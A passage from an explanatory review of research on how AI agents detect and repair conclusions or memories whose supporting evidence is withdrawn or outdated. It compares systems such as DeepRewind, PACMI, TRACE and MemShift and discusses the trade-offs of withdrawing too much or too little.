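| With blocking only | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| With blocking and rollback | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Blocking produced most of the improvement. Rollback helped on its own but added only 0.6 points of recall when combined with blocking, perhaps because blocking left few bad commitments to repair.

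The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts a commitment as invalidated when later evidence meets the thresholds that trigger a rollback, so it relies on DeepRewind's own criterion for a bad commitment. It also counts a wrong commitment as sound if the agent never finds strong evidence against it, so it misses the most entrenched mistakes. Nobody checked the accuracy of the graph or GPT-4o's predictions, because the test tasks don't come with correct graphs. The researchers tried only a few settings and kept the best one.

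Recall is a better test because the reference insights don't depend on DeepRewind's graph. The gain in recall is statistically significant but much smaller than the fall in invalidated commitments, and the reports still missed about four fifths of the insights. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 as the agent, without DeepRewind, raised recall by 20 points. So committing too early was probably not the main reason these reports were incomplete.

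The most interesting results for entrenchment come from a test in which the agent started with the least plausible of five competing hypotheses. Later evidence invalidated 46.4% of its commitments without DeepRewind and 20.2% with it. The bad start lowered recall by 3.3 points without DeepRewind and by 1.7 points with it, so the agent's results depended less on its starting hypothesis when it used DeepRewind.

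Abaskohi and colleagues also planted synthetic evidence at the start of some runs. When it contradicted the claim under study, the agent avoided adopting the planted position in 76.0% of runs with DeepRewind and 38.2% without. When it supported the claim, the figures were 72.4% and 43.8%. Blocking commitments at random would also raise these percentages, but the contradictory evidence lowered recall by only 1.4 points with DeepRewind, compared with 2.7 without, which suggests that the blocking was at least somewhat selective.

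All this is fairly cheap. DeepRewind added about 5 model calls per task and made the runs 14% longer.

### When a remembered fact goes out of date

An approved conclusion can also become wrong because the world changes. Repairing it is a similar problem, which researchers have studied in agents that keep memories between tasks.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give each memory one of four labels: active, needs verification, historical only or superseded. Suppose an agent booking a hotel learns that its intended choice has sold out. The system marks the old memory as superseded, a claim that depends on it as needing verification, and a decision based on that claim as historical only. Similar memories that don't depend on the old one stay active.

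In a test of 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best alternative. But PACMI used dependency links supplied by annotators, which the alternative didn't have. Most of the benefit came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, PACMI's errors on the 100 questions that assume an outdated fact rose from 3 to 50.

Switching off the withdrawal of dependent memories raised total errors only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had six old memories and one new fact, and the system retrieved five entries per question. The retrieved entries therefore nearly always included the new fact, however the old memories were labelled. The test also couldn't measure the harm from withdrawing too much, because every memory downstream of the change was affected. The test shows that the withdrawal procedure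 works when the links are right, but not yet that it improves answers.

PACMI keeps outdated memories instead of overwriting them, and the test results support that choice. It answered every question about the past correctly, while a method that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% correctly.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find the links. An agent leaves a team, four teammates change the shared plans while it is away, and the agent returns with its old memories. A new destination, for instance, can make a saved train recommendation useless even if nobody mentions the train. When the agent returns, a broad search proposes changes that might undermine each memory, and a second check decides whether each proposed change really makes that memory unusable.

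On a benchmark of such unstated consequences, TRACE scored 18.5 to 27.5 points higher than the best of five simpler methods, depending on the model. With a Qwen model, TRACE scored 52.3% and the best simpler method scored 30.0%. That method was a reimplementation of *MemTX* (2026), a system that repairs memories by following recorded links. Without the step that looks for hidden dependencies, TRACE scored 26.5%, so that step accounts for its advantage.

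TRACE brought no consistent gain when the updates stated explicitly what they replaced, and it used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods. On part of the benchmark, a more thorough method that updates its stored memories as new information arrives scored 80.6%, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used four times as many tokens as TRACE. Xiong and colleagues note that TRACE can miss a dependency and let an outdated memory through, or check too broadly and discard a useful one.

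### When a model hears that a reason no longer holds

A simpler approach is to tell the model that a premise has been withdrawn and let it work out the consequences. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with ten open models of up to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the model picks B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, but B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

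Every model got essentially all the initial questions right. After the withdrawal, average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. In the second case, the models often dropped the conclusion along with the reason, as if withdrawing A in the factory example also meant withdrawing E.

The models didn't always err in this direction. On a task about tracking changing situations, accuracy was 64.5% when the answer should stand and 56.4% when it should change. On one set of logic problems the order reversed, with 28.6% accuracy when the answer should stand and 42.3% when it should change. The models had initially answered only about half of those problems correctly, so part of the difficulty was the logic itself.

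Models may make some of the wrong changes because they read too much into the message. In ordinary conversation, someone who withdraws the reason for choosing B often means that B is the wrong choice. Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models overreact to criticism fits this explanation. In the priority task, some models seemed to exclude the candidate instead of comparing all three scores.

Writing out brief reasoning raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stand. Asking five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding an average of 3.2 points across four tasks. Training on the priority task made those models nearly perfect on it, but they improved by only 2 to 6 points at keeping right answers on the other tasks. The models in this study are fairly small, and stronger ones may do better. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on a model's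 reaction to a withdrawn premise if software can work out which conclusions have lost their support.

### Finding the links

Software can easily trace which conclusions a mistake affects once it has a record of what each conclusion depends on. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) uses fictional criminal, medical and financial case files in which some of the evidence later turns out to be invalid. In one task, systems must identify which conclusions no longer hold and which are still supported by other evidence. The best system working from the written files answered 18.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 81.8% for a model given the true dependency graph. Some of the improvement came from easier reading, because the graph also replaced long narratives with structured data.

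*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 64 scenarios from these files to test a program that follows recorded links. Given the true links, the program found exactly the affected steps every time. When it withdrew only the steps directly connected to the invalid evidence, it was exactly right in only 13 scenarios, because it missed conclusions further down the chain, like D in the factory example. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given a short list of the relevant links, and 61 when given the whole case in structured form.

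Recording the links can take many more tokens than using them. He and colleagues also had GPT-4o build the record from raw text, which took about 97,000 tokens for a text of 6,000 tokens and 495,000 for one of 32,000. Later questions then took fewer tokens than rereading the full text each time, and the savings made up for building the record after about 16 questions. For a text that an agent consults only once or twice, building the record would use more tokens than it saves.

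A system can't find and withdraw a conclusion that depends on a mistake if it has no record of that dependence. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reduced agents' exposure to invalid memories to zero, from a range of 69.8% to 94.3%, by withdrawing everything downstream before starting repairs. But that result assumes a complete record of what influenced what. *MemTX* lists unrecorded derivations as an inherent limit of its method. It also notes that some consequences can't be undone, such as a refund an agent has already paid because of a false belief.

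Asking a model to cite its sources doesn't produce a complete record either. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that keeps conclusions such as a list of the user's important contacts, defined by how often they have recently met. A system that watches only the records the model cited can miss a new meeting that should add someone to the list. It missed 16.9% of the changed items after records changed, and 32.4% after the user changed some of the definitions. In the second case, it detected every change of definition but missed later changes to the records. A system that watched every record in the relevant sources missed almost nothing, but it redid over 99% of the items that hadn't changed.

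Some missing links are harmless. In the factory example, a record could leave out the link from A to E, because B is enough to establish E. If A is withdrawn, E correctly stays, and if B is withdrawn, the system reconsiders E and finds that A still supports it. Leaving out the link from A to C would be harmful, because C has no other support and would wrongly stay if A were withdrawn.

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* that language models are good at telling these cases apart. They asked a model to record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, the recorded links led to only about half of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact, but across all chain lengths they led to 95% to 100% of the conclusions that had become wrong. The same number of links chosen at random, with the same overall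 accuracy, led to only about two thirds of them. The share of true links in a record is therefore a poor predictor of how well the record will support repairs.

The test used simple yes-or-no rules, which the recording model could see, so the links were easier to identify than in a research report. On questions where every step depended on the one before, there were almost no links to spare.

### Withdrawing too much or too little

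In Chae and colleagues' test, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong. Withdrawing them all without replacing any would remove about three right conclusions for every wrong one. That is worthwhile only if a wrong conclusion does at least three times as much harm as losing a right one. This may well be true when an agent is about to pay a refund, which it can't easily take back, but it often isn't for background notes in a research report.

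Redoing the withdrawn work changes the calculation. If a share $s$ of the dependent conclusions is wrong and the model redoes each one correctly with probability $r$, redoing them all leaves more right conclusions than doing nothing only when

$$r > 1 - s.$$

When $s$ is a quarter, the model has to be right more than 75% of the time. The small model in Xu and colleagues' main test fell far short of this on items such as the contact list. After a definition changed, a memory that detected nearly every change and used this model to redo the work gave the right value for 6.7% of the changed items, compared with 7.5% for a memory that never detected any change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 redid 91.8% of such items correctly when it had every relevant record, and an exact program did better.

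The information needed to redo the work must also be available. Open Deep Research keeps only a few passages from each page, so an agent that withdraws a sound finding may have to search for its evidence again. DeepRewind and PACMI reduce this risk by marking doubtful work instead of deleting it, but the marks prevent further mistakes only if the agent checks the marked work before building on it.
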